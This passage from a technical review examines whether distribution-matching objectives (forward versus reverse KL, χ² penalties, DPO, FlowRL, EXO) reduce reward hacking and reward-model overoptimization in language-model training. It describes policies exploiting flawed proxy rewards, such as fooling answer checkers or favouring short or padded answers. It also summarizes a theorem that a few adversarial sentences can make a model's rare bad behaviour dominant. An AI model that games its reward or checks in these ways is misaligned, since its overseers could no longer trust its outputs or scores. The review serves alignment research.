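To explain these results, the paper proves that training on samples from the current policy minimizes a regularized reverse KL to the optimal policy, even if the loss is a weighted likelihood. The same loss on fixed samples from the base model minimizes forward KL. Mode-seeking therefore depends partly on the source of the samples, so comparing on-policy reinforcement learning with offline weighted likelihood cannot isolate the effect of the divergence.

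Fresh samples and negative gradients are most useful for moving probability to rare, high-scoring responses, which could also encourage reward hacking because exploits are rare and score highly. In the length tasks, short answers really were better, so moving towards them counted as success.

Pushing responses down can also raise the probability of responses outside the dataset. In some runs, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses and shifted that probability to responses outside the dataset, which Tajwar and colleagues note might be good or bad. This happened with the Pythia model but not with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose training pairs differed more from each other. Training against an unsafe answer may therefore shift its probability to responses that no annotator has rated.

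Later tests support the claim about on-policy data, with qualifications. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, found that DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses improved the model in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from aya-3B instead, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes this difference to the origin of the data rather than its quality. That is plausible because aya-3B's responses worked well for training aya-3B itself, though they could still be too weak to teach a larger model.

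*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that whether on-policy data works better than off-policy data depends on the model. It tested two rounds of DPO with every combination of the two. On-policy data worked better for Llama-3 throughout, and for Zephyr after a first round on off-policy data, while off-policy data worked better for Phi-2. The paper proposes that a model has to learn preferences from outside data before it benefits from refining its own output. This is consistent with the fact that a model that rarely gives good answers produces few good samples to learn from.

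*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) split the gradient of Qwen3-1.7B into the part that raises preferred responses and the part that lowers rejected ones, then checked whether each part pointed towards the final model. In on-policy DPO, only the raising part pointed towards it at first. The lowering part pointed towards it by step 120, and the raising part pointed away from it by step 150. Off-policy DPO showed a similar switch, so the source of the data alone does not determine which part points towards the final model.

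### Coverage and the χ² penalty

A reward model also depends on its samples. If annotators compared only responses from the base model, the reward model may be accurate on those and wrong about responses that rarely appeared. Theorists measure this risk with a coverage coefficient, which for a policy π is

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The coefficient equals 1 for the base model and becomes very large when the policy often gives responses that the base model almost never gives. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a related coefficient to bound how far a trained model is from an ideal one. For a likelihood method similar to DPO, the bound on the forward KL grows with the coefficient and shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The paper claims a better guarantee for an on-policy reverse-KL method, also measured in forward KL. Training with the mode-seeking reverse KL can therefore come with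 a guarantee in the mass-covering forward KL, if the network can represent the ideal model.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is too weak to keep a policy to responses on which its reward model is reliable. Under that penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's base probability by as much as exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, p* gives the exploit 905 times its base probability. The KL divergence from the base model is only about 6 nats, but the coverage coefficient is about 820. The square root of that coefficient is the factor of about 29 in the earlier bound on the reward model's average overestimate, so a modest KL divergence does not rule out a large overestimate.

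They add a χ² penalty, which is half the coverage coefficient up to a constant. With z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the optimum satisfies

z + log z = (r(y) − λ)/β,

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The usual optimum has only log z on the left. For large z, the extra term dominates, so z grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, and it never exceeds about 1 + R/β. The next table compares the two optima in the four-response example.

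| β | Unsafe, KL only | Exploit, KL only | Unsafe, KL + χ² | Exploit, KL + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 12% | 0.99% | 0.48% |
| 0.5 | 0.0006% | 91% | 0.06% | 0.92% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 4.1% |

At any β, the combined penalty leaves more probability on the unsafe response, but it allows a much smaller β. At β = 0.1, the helpful answer gets 96% of the probability and the mean true reward is 1.92, whereas with KL alone the mean true reward never exceeds about 1.35. This works because the exploit is rare under the base model. The penalty would protect far less against an overrated response that the base model gives 6% of the time, and it does not help with harm that the reward model misses.

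The KL term keeps a little probability on every response. With the χ² penalty alone, the optimum can give low-scoring responses zero probability, as it does for the unsafe response at β = 1. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because it lets them write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, and so train without a separate reward model. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z and clips extreme values.

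Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π_c, whose coverage coefficient is C. With n comparisons and high probability, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π_c's by at most a constant times

A·√(C/n) + β·C + A²/(β·n).

The middle term is the loss from staying close to the base model, and the last is the loss from overoptimization. With the best β for π_c, the total is of order A·√(C/n). The learned policy therefore performs nearly as well as any policy the data covers well, even if the data poorly covers other policies that the network could represent. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent.

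The theorem assumes that the network can represent the optimum for the combined penalty and that its implied rewards are bounded. The factor A grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best β depends on quantities that developers do not know. More importantly for reward hacking, the theorem assumes that annotators' choices are noisy but unbiased evidence of the true reward, so it covers errors from having too little data. If annotators consistently prefer padded answers, more data will reinforce the error.

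The paper illustrates the difference with four responses. One has a base probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a base probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. About 14% of large datasets contain neither rare response, so the reward model may wrongly give a high score to the rare response whose true reward is 0. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, DPO's optimum then gives that response half its probability, while χPO's gives it about 0.4%.

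Huang and colleagues prove that DPO still fails on the four-response construction when supervised training on the base model's responses is added. They also prove that this combination has no comparable guarantee unless the set of policies meets a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy. The added term is a forward-KL penalty towards the base model, so the failure is a counterexample to the idea that a mass-covering penalty in itself protects against overoptimization.

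They also compared χPO with DPO on summarization, training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and using GPT-4o as the judge. Each entry is the percentage of comparisons won against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

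χPO tolerates long training and a small β far better than DPO does. The comparison flatters it somewhat, because χPO has an additional penalty at every β and stays closer to the base model. When each method uses its best setting in the table, the difference is within the margin of error. A developer who can measure true quality and stop in time may gain little from χPO, but one who cannot would lose much less with it.

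## Experiments on whether distribution matching reduces reward hacking

In the comparison of χPO with DPO, a judge not used in training scored the final summaries. Most experiments on distribution matching lack such an independent score, so their results can't distinguish a better policy from one that exploits an error in its reward. A test of the mass-covering claim must also change the divergence while keeping the target and the samples fixed.

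### Proxy and true reward under ordinary optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

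With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve is gentler and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later went up to n = 60,000.

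Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy did not overoptimize more. The 6-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Nearly all of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they maximized reward and had no reward-tilted target. In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added the usual penalty, which turns the objective into a reverse-KL fit to p*. At any given KL divergence from the base model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. It affected the gold score only by stopping the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as early stopping would.

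We would expect this if p* were no safer than other distributions at the same KL divergence from the base model. By construction, p* has the highest proxy reward of any distribution at that divergence, so a policy closer to p* should earn more proxy reward than others at the same divergence. In these runs, the additional proxy reward came with no additional true reward. The evidence comes from one policy size and one proxy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

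They also mention a puzzle. PPO contains an implicit penalty on KL(π_old‖π), where π_old is a recent version of the policy, and this penalty appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one. The implicit penalty is in the mass-covering direction, but this is unlikely to be the reason, because successive versions of a policy are so close that the two directions of KL between them are almost equal.

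### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still overoptimize. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They applied three losses to the same fixed dataset: DPO, IPO (which uses a squared loss instead of DPO's logistic one) and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss). They tried seven values of β for each loss. They measured true quality by the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

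As the policies moved away from the base model, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fit these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest overoptimized little or not at all under IPO.

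Han and colleagues showed that DPO is a special case of a forward-KL fit to the reward-tilted target, so here a loss with a mass-covering interpretation did overoptimize. This is limited evidence against the general claim that mass-covering objectives resist reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the overoptimization to how much a loss on pairs leaves unconstrained, and a forward-KL fit that weighted samples from the whole target might behave differently.

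Another of their plots is relevant to the forward-KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π). They estimated this KL from the policy's log-probabilities for preferred answers in held-out data, which is reasonable if the base model has already learned to imitate such answers. The win rate also rose and then fell when plotted against this estimate. Penalizing the forward KL could stop a policy before its win rate starts to fall, but the plot gives no reason to expect a higher peak win rate.

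The team also tested how well the length of a response predicted how far training had raised its probability. Length explained more of the change in small models than in large ones. It also explained more under small KL budgets than under large ones, which is a drawback of a tight penalty. The team suggests that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the overoptimization. Training loss and the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs barely predicted the win rate, so a developer could not use either to decide when to stop training.

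### The tilted distribution itself

A trained policy's errors can come from the target distribution or from how closely the policy fits it. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) removed fitting error by evaluating the target distribution, p*, without training a policy. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the base model, weighted each response by its exponentiated proxy reward and averaged the true rewards. This weighted average estimates the true reward of p*, but it misses responses too rare to appear in the sample.

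They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached across optimization strengths. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.1% of the variation under exponential tilting and 99.2% under best-of-n. For the larger proxies, it explained at least 97% with clean labels and about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

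The data don't always distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well, and it fits slightly better when that proxy's labels are noisy. The data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, so the returns to more preference data diminish very fast for both p* and best-of-n.

The paper derives the formula from a model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt, and K the policy's KL divergence from the base model. No policy that learns from M comparisons can then raise the mean true reward by more than

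σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first argument of the minimum reproduces the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues observed early in optimization. The second is a ceiling set by the amount of data. Moving further from the base model stops helping once K exceeds about log(2pM), so doubling the data extends the useful divergence by only about 0.7 nats. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 37%.

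The ceiling applies to any policy trained on the same comparisons, regardless of the divergence used. A mass-covering loss could therefore help a policy approach the ceiling but could not raise it.

The theory does not describe exploits, however. The construction that comes close to the ceiling uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder makes true reward level off but never fall, which isn't guaranteed for a proxy with systematic errors. In the experiments, every training prompt came with 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. The gains may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. An exploit with a base probability of one in 100,000 would also be missing from 92% of the pools. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences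 and trained policies as future work.

### FlowRL and the base model's odds

Supporters of distribution matching often cite a method that trains reasoning models on mathematics and code. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, argue that reward maximizers such as PPO and GRPO overfit the dominant mode of the reward and neglect rarer valid solutions. FlowRL uses a loss from generative flow networks, models that learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. In its basic form the loss is

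( log Z + log π(y) − r(y)/β − log π_ref(y) )²,

where a small extra network learns Z. The loss is zero for every response exactly when the policy equals p*. For samples from the current policy, its average gradient points the same way as that of the reverse KL. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues say so openly, and explain that they chose reverse KL because they can sample from the policy but not from the target. A method that people cite for its coverage of modes therefore minimizes the mode-seeking divergence.

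FlowRL's working version differs from this formula in ways that change the target. It draws eight answers to each prompt, rescales their rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and multiplies the rescaled rewards by 15, which corresponds to β = 1/15. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, their rescaled rewards differ by at least 2 before this multiplication. The tilt therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least e³⁰, or about ten trillion. FlowRL also divides both log-probabilities by the length of the answer, which for answers of 1,000 tokens raises the exponent from 30 to 30,000.

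The target is in effect the base model restricted to answers that pass the check. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and fools the checker with a wrong answer 0.1% of the time. Both kinds of answer get the same reward, so the target keeps their relative frequency from the base model, and wrong answers make up about 9% of it. Pure reward maximization could end with either kind at 100%. If the base model solves a harder problem only 0.01% of the time and still fools the checker 0.1% of the time, wrong answers would make up about 91% of the target. Matching the distribution would therefore limit hacking on easy problems but do little about it on hard ones.

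None of the FlowRL experiments tests whether distribution matching reduces reward hacking. The team trained Qwen2.5 models and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. The paper's headline gains of 5.1 over PPO and 10.0 over GRPO are these differences in percentage points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.7 points over PPO and 3.2 over GRPO. At both model sizes, FlowRL did worse than both other methods on one of the six benchmarks, AMC 2023. FlowRL also led on three coding benchmarks, and GPT-4o-mini rated its solutions nearly twice as diverse as those from PPO, the next most diverse method.

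Accuracy and diversity are useful, but an answer key supplied both the training reward and the test score, so a flaw in the checking would raise both. It is also hard to tell what produced the accuracy. Removing the weights that correct for samples from a slightly older policy lowered the smaller model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, below every reward-maximizing baseline.

### Two methods called DMPO

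Two unrelated papers use the name Distribution Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). Both present forward KL as the fix for a policy that ends up producing only one kind of answer, but only one of their methods minimizes it.

Zhu and colleagues' method for diffusion language models fits p* with weighted samples from an older copy of the policy. The next table gives percent accuracy for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, with 256-token outputs.

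| Benchmark | Best earlier reinforcement-learning method | Forward-KL method |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 38.0 | 38.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 67.2 | 80.9 |
| Sudoku | 24.2 | 63.8 |

Almost all of the improvement is on puzzles, and the Sudoku figure depends heavily on the starting model. After the same training, a LLaDA model that had first learned from worked examples reached 25.7% on Sudoku, and one that had first gone through DPO reached 24.5%. If covering the target were enough to produce the large gain, more of the gain would probably remain with a different starting model.

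The experiments do not test the paper's claim about reward hacking, because they include neither a flawed reward nor a second measure of quality. One comparison comes close to varying only the divergence. It replaces the weighted likelihood with a loss that has the same optimum but trains the policy by contrasting the target with the older copy of the policy. Reward on Sudoku rose fastest under this loss for the first thousand steps and then became unstable. But the curves show training reward, and none comes from a reverse-KL version.

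*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the other DMPO and describes it as an approximation to forward KL. This method computes two distributions over a group of answers from the policy, one a softmax of the rewards divided by a temperature and the other a softmax of the policy's average log-probability per token. It then adds the mean squared difference between the two distributions to the ordinary GRPO loss.

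A squared difference is not mass-covering in the usual sense. It is symmetric, so it approximates forward and reverse KL equally well when the two distributions are close. It is also bounded, which limits the penalty for abandoning an answer, whereas under forward KL that penalty can grow without limit. Li and colleagues chose a bounded objective because the unbounded gradients of forward KL could destabilize training.

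The matching term omits the base model, which matters more for reward hacking. In the four-response example, suppose each response were a single token and the policy matched the rewards perfectly at a temperature of 1. The exploit would get 98% of the probability, compared with 12% under p*, because the matching term ignores how rare it is in the base model. The averaging over tokens makes the tilt toward high-reward answers stronger as answers get longer, so a perfect match does not sample answers in proportion to their exponentiated reward, contrary to the paper's conclusion. For two answers of 400 tokens at a temperature of 1, a reward difference of 0.1 would multiply the odds by e⁴⁰. Only the GRPO part of the loss, with its own KL penalty, keeps the policy near the base model.

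The experiments use combinatorial problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. A program checks whether each solution is valid and compares its quality with that of a solution from a standard heuristic. The resulting ratio is both the main part of the reward and the main test score. The method scored 43.9% on text versions of the problems and 43.1% on versions with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Its average accuracy on mathematics was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

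In the ablation, distribution matching alone barely changed the quality ratio, which was 38.5% compared with 38.4% for GRPO. A version with Jensen–Shannon divergence reached 38.6%. The table lists 43.9% for the full method, but that figure seems to come from the text benchmark, while the GRPO row matches the benchmark with images, so 43.1% is probably the fairer comparison. With either figure, the gain came from combining distribution matching with the rest of the method. The trained policy also had lower entropy than the GRPO policy, which is odd for a method meant to spread probability more widely. Li and colleagues call this "structured diversity", but they infer diversity mostly from the quality of the solutions.

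Li and colleagues' comparison provides an outside check on FlowRL. On mathematics, with a different 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and different training data, FlowRL averaged 40.2%, below GRPO's 42.5%. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well and may have tuned FlowRL less carefully than its inventors did. Still, FlowRL's lead over reward maximizers seems to depend on the setting.

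### Tilting the noise of a frozen generator

The most direct evidence with held-out measures comes from image, text and protein generators that need only one to five steps. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, leave such a generator unchanged and train a second model to choose the random noise that goes into it. If g(z) is the output for noise z, the noise should follow

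q*(z) = q_0(z)·exp(r(g(z))/β) / Z,

where q_0 is the generator's normal input distribution. The generator is deterministic, so passing noise from q* through it gives exactly p*.

The noise model minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖q*), using samples from an older copy of itself. Passing both distributions through the generator cannot increase the divergence between them, so the output distributions are at least as close as the noise distributions. In practice, training replaces the KL penalty with a squared difference and uses a heuristic for the probability ratios, so it only approximates this objective.

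For images, the rewards were a learned predictor of aesthetic ratings and the compressibility of the image file. Two measures not used in training tracked side effects: ImageReward, a model of human preferences that reflects how well an image fits its prompt, and a measure of diversity among the images. With four generation steps, Flow-GRPO, which trains the generator itself by policy gradient, raised the rewards but substantially lowered both held-out measures. The noise model also raised the rewards and kept both held-out measures higher than Flow-GRPO did. With a single step, training the generator directly barely improved the reward, so those runs provide little evidence about reward hacking.

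The text experiment steered a small generator towards politics or science. The reward was another model's estimate of whether a text was about the topic. Direct training made the text more predictable to GPT-2, which is normally a sign of fluency, but also less varied in its words. Together, these changes showed that the text had become repetitive, though it would have seemed improved if judged by predictability alone. The noise model raised the reward from 0.14 to 0.94 on one topic and kept predictability and word variety near their original values.

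For proteins, the reward favored a more varied mix of structural elements. The noise model raised the reward from −0.85 to 0.81, with a wide spread between runs (± 0.24). The held-out check tested whether some amino acid sequence could plausibly fold into each generated structure. The share of structures that passed fell to zero under Flow-GRPO but remained much higher under the noise model.

In these experiments the proxy rises, and independent measures of quality collapse under one method but largely hold up under another. Shin and colleagues used the mode-seeking divergence and note that many of the baselines aim at the same reward-tilted target. The methods differ most in which part of the system training can change. A frozen generator can produce only outputs that it could already produce, while direct training can damage the generator. The result shows that a reverse-KL method can avoid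 severe overoptimization, but it is not evidence that coverage of the target was responsible.

It also does not test true reward. ImageReward and the diversity score measure damage from the optimization, and compressibility is not a proxy for anything people want from an image. The noise model may also have had less opportunity to exploit the aesthetic predictor, since on one generator it raised the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.46, while picking the best of 32 ordinary images reached 6.57.

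### How many studies isolate the divergence

The next table sets out what each study optimized and how it measured success.

| Study | Target | Divergence or loss | Samples | Separate measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PPO | None in most runs, p* in those with a KL penalty | Expected reward, or reverse KL | Policy | Gold reward model |
| Rafailov and colleagues | p*, implied by preference pairs | DPO, IPO and SLiC losses | Fixed dataset | GPT-4 win rate |
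| Aouad and colleagues | p* | None, no policy trained | Base model | Gold reward model |
| Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, FlowRL | Close to the base model restricted to correct answers | Squared loss equivalent to reverse KL | Policy, slightly older copy | None |
| Zhu and colleagues, diffusion language models | p* | Forward KL with subtracted baselines | Older copy of policy | None |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax of rewards in a group | Squared difference plus GRPO | Policy | None |
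| Shin and colleagues | p*, through the noise | Approximate reverse KL | Older copy of noise model | Side effects on quality and diversity |

A proper test would change only the direction of the KL divergence and measure true reward separately. None of the seven studies changes only the direction. Two of them, the Sudoku experiment with the contrasting loss and the ablation in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, compare losses on a roughly fixed target, but both score the result with the training reward. The f-DPG experiments on GPT-2, which are not among the seven, did change only the direction, but they also scored the result with the training reward. Rafailov and colleagues come closest to a proper test, comparing DPO, IPO and SLiC on the same preference pairs with an independent judge. However, IPO and SLiC are not the reverse-KL counterparts of DPO, and different losses on pairs can have different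 optima.

In the studies that measured quality separately from the proxy, true reward depended on how far optimization went and how good the proxy was. Overoptimization appeared under pure reward maximization, under a reverse-KL fit to p* and under DPO, whose loss can be read as a forward KL. The design choices that the best results depended on were when to stop training, how much preference data to use, how large the model was and which part of the system training could change.

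The studies that claim an advantage for distribution matching did not measure reward hacking. Their accuracy gains may well be real, and a policy that keeps several ways of solving a problem could also be less likely to settle on a single exploit. But no experiment reviewed here has shown that a forward-KL policy exploits a flawed reward either less or more than a reverse-KL policy with the same target and proxy reward.

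## Experiments on probability left on bad responses

A policy that gives a bad response once in 100,000 draws has a 99% chance of giving none in a test of a thousand responses, but will give about a hundred over ten million. Average scores also hide such a tail. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* evaluated its safety task on the BeaverTails dataset by the average reward at each divergence from the base model. If bad responses score 10 points below the rest, this rate lowers the average by only 0.0001.

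### From a rare behavior to a reliable one

An attacker can prompt a model to produce a response that would rarely turn up by chance. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, a prompt of a few sentences can make a rare behavior the model's usual one.

They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

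P = w·P_bad + (1 − w)·P_good,

where w is the weight of the badly behaved part. The theorem assumes that w is above zero and that the average score of P_bad stays at or below some negative level γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences from P_bad, the KL divergence from P_bad to P_good for the next sentence must average more than d nats. Then, for any ε > 0, some prompt of

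(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

The attacker builds this prompt from sentences that P_bad would typically write. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds that the text comes from P_bad by roughly e^d or more. After about log(1/w)/d sentences the odds are even, and soon after that the model continues almost entirely as P_bad would.

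The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, lowering w from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the length from 1.5 sentences to 2.7. Wolf and colleagues estimated that d is between 5 and 20 for Llama models. If only P_bad gives bad responses, the same change in w reduces the expected number of bad responses in ten million ordinary draws from 100 to 0.001. If forward and reverse KL leave different amounts of probability on bad responses, the difference could therefore matter a great deal to ordinary users but very little to an attacker who knows what to write. Selecting the best-behaved of n responses also does little to stop such an attacker, since it adds only log(n)/d to the required length, or 0.7 sentences for n = 1,000.

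The theorem requires more than a small probability of bad behaviour. Suppose a model writes an insult in one sentence out of 100,000, independently of the preceding text. Insults in the prompt don't make further insults more likely, so no prompt can turn this model abusive. The theorem doesn't apply because no part of the model's distribution with a fixed positive weight keeps producing insults. A model that becomes more cautious after hostile text would also violate the assumptions. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is one convenient way of modelling a language model's "personas", and they leave more realistic assumptions to future work. Their conclusion that an adversarial prompt can reverse any realistic alignment of a frozen model is stronger than the theorem supports.

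Their experiments suggest that at least one model behaved much as the theory predicts. Nobody knows how to extract P_bad from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to display a bad behavior and used it as a stand-in. They fed sentences from this copy to the original chat model. On the personality trait agreeableness, the chat model's behavior turned negative after roughly three sentences, close to what the fitted values of w and d implied. A standard aligning prompt at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. Estimates of w across the behaviors they studied ranged from about 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹³, so a tiny weight gave little protection. But these behaviors were statements of opinion and personality from a 2023 model, not dangerous instructions.

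They also found that d was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before alignment training. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. If so, much of the benefit against attackers could disappear. For example, cutting w from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies log(1/w) by five, but a fivefold rise in d would cancel that.

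If its assumptions hold, the theorem applies to forward-KL and reverse-KL policies alike, and the divergence changes only w and d.

### EXO and the base model's long tail

Ji and colleagues provided an early comparison of the two directions on language models. Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), draws K responses from the base model and forms two distributions over that group. One, p_r, is the softmax of the rewards divided by β. The other, p_π, gives each response a share proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y). The two losses are

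forward: −Σ p_r·log p_π, and reverse (EXO): KL(p_π‖p_r).

They prove that as K goes to infinity, the first loss has the same gradient as the forward KL to p*, and the second has the same gradient as the reverse KL. Both results hold for any policy parameters.

The forward loss generalizes DPO. Ordinary DPO uses K = 2, replaces p_r with the annotator's choice and applies β to the policy's log-ratio rather than to the reward. The theorem requires unlimited samples from the base model, so it doesn't show that DPO on a fixed set of pairs minimizes forward KL. With a finite K, the forward loss also lowers the probability of some samples, unlike the plain weighted likelihood described earlier. At the first step, every response has a share of 1/K under p_π, so the loss pushes down any response whose weight is below 1/K.

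The first experiment used GPT-2 large to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the oracle, or true reward, and the team trained a separate reward model, the proxy, on preference pairs that the classifier had labelled. EXO and the forward loss shared the same proxy, source of samples and target, and the oracle scored the results, so this experiment tests the direction of the KL better than most of the experiments on distribution matching. EXO achieved a higher oracle reward than the forward loss at the same KL divergence from the base model. Going from K = 4 to K = 8 worsened the forward loss's trade-off between reward and KL, while EXO's began to settle.

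Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to forward KL spreading probability between the target's modes. That explanation is reasonable because a larger K brings the loss closer to a true forward KL. However, the comparison somewhat favors EXO, since the usual objective J trades reward against the same KL divergence shown on the plot's horizontal axis. The plot also leaves out the proxy reward, which would help show why the forward-KL policy did worse. It may have exploited the reward model more, or it may have fitted the target less well.

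The second experiment did report both kinds of score. The team trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and compared its summaries with the ones annotators had preferred. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won, as judged first by a reward model trained on the preference data and then by GPT-4.

| Method | Reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 23.7 | 30.5 |
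| EXO on pairs | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| Forward-KL loss with reward model | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| EXO with reward model | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| PPO | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 samples | 75.8 | 60.0 |

EXO beat the forward-KL loss by 37 points according to the reward model and by 23 according to GPT-4. Part of its lead under the reward model may therefore be overfitting, but most of it carried over to an independent judge. This counts against the idea that a mode-seeking fit necessarily gains its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. The direction of the KL doesn't fully explain EXO's results, though, because PPO also aims at a reverse-KL fit and finished 12 points behind EXO with GPT-4 as the judge.

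In a third result, which critics of mass-covering objectives may find more striking, DPO gave too much probability to the base model's long tail for one film-review prompt. The team drew 256 responses to the prompt from the base model, sorted them by their probability under that model, and estimated how much each trained policy had raised or lowered that probability. EXO followed the ideal policy closely where the base model's probability was high.

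That tail is defined by low probability, not harm, so it includes unusual but excellent reviews and may exclude common insults. Any single long text is improbable, so the plot doesn't show whether the policies differed in the total probability they gave to a class of bad responses. The plot also comes from training on pairs (K = 2), where the theorem's condition fails badly. It is consistent with the critics' claim, but a conclusion about safety would require sorting responses by harm.

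### A target that excludes every wrong answer

A clearer measurement of leftover probability comes from Kruszewski and colleagues, who removed bad answers from the target altogether. A proof checker gives each answer a value v(y) of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the filtered target is

p(y) = π_ref(y)·v(y) / Z.

Correct answers keep their relative odds from the base model. The reward-tilted distribution with reward v also approaches this distribution as β goes to zero. Any probability the policy gives to wrong answers is therefore excess mass, which the failure rate on a single attempt measures directly.

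α-DPG is a version of f-DPG that uses α-divergences. At α = 0 the divergence is forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it approaches reverse KL. Reverse KL itself is infinite for this target, as it was in the GPT-2 word tasks that excluded some texts.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems for Lean, a system that checks formal proofs automatically. They then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column shows the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

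| Training | Correct on one attempt | Wrong on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 44.7 | 86.5 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 38.2 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 33.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.995 (near reverse KL) | 72.0 | 28.0 | 82.5 |
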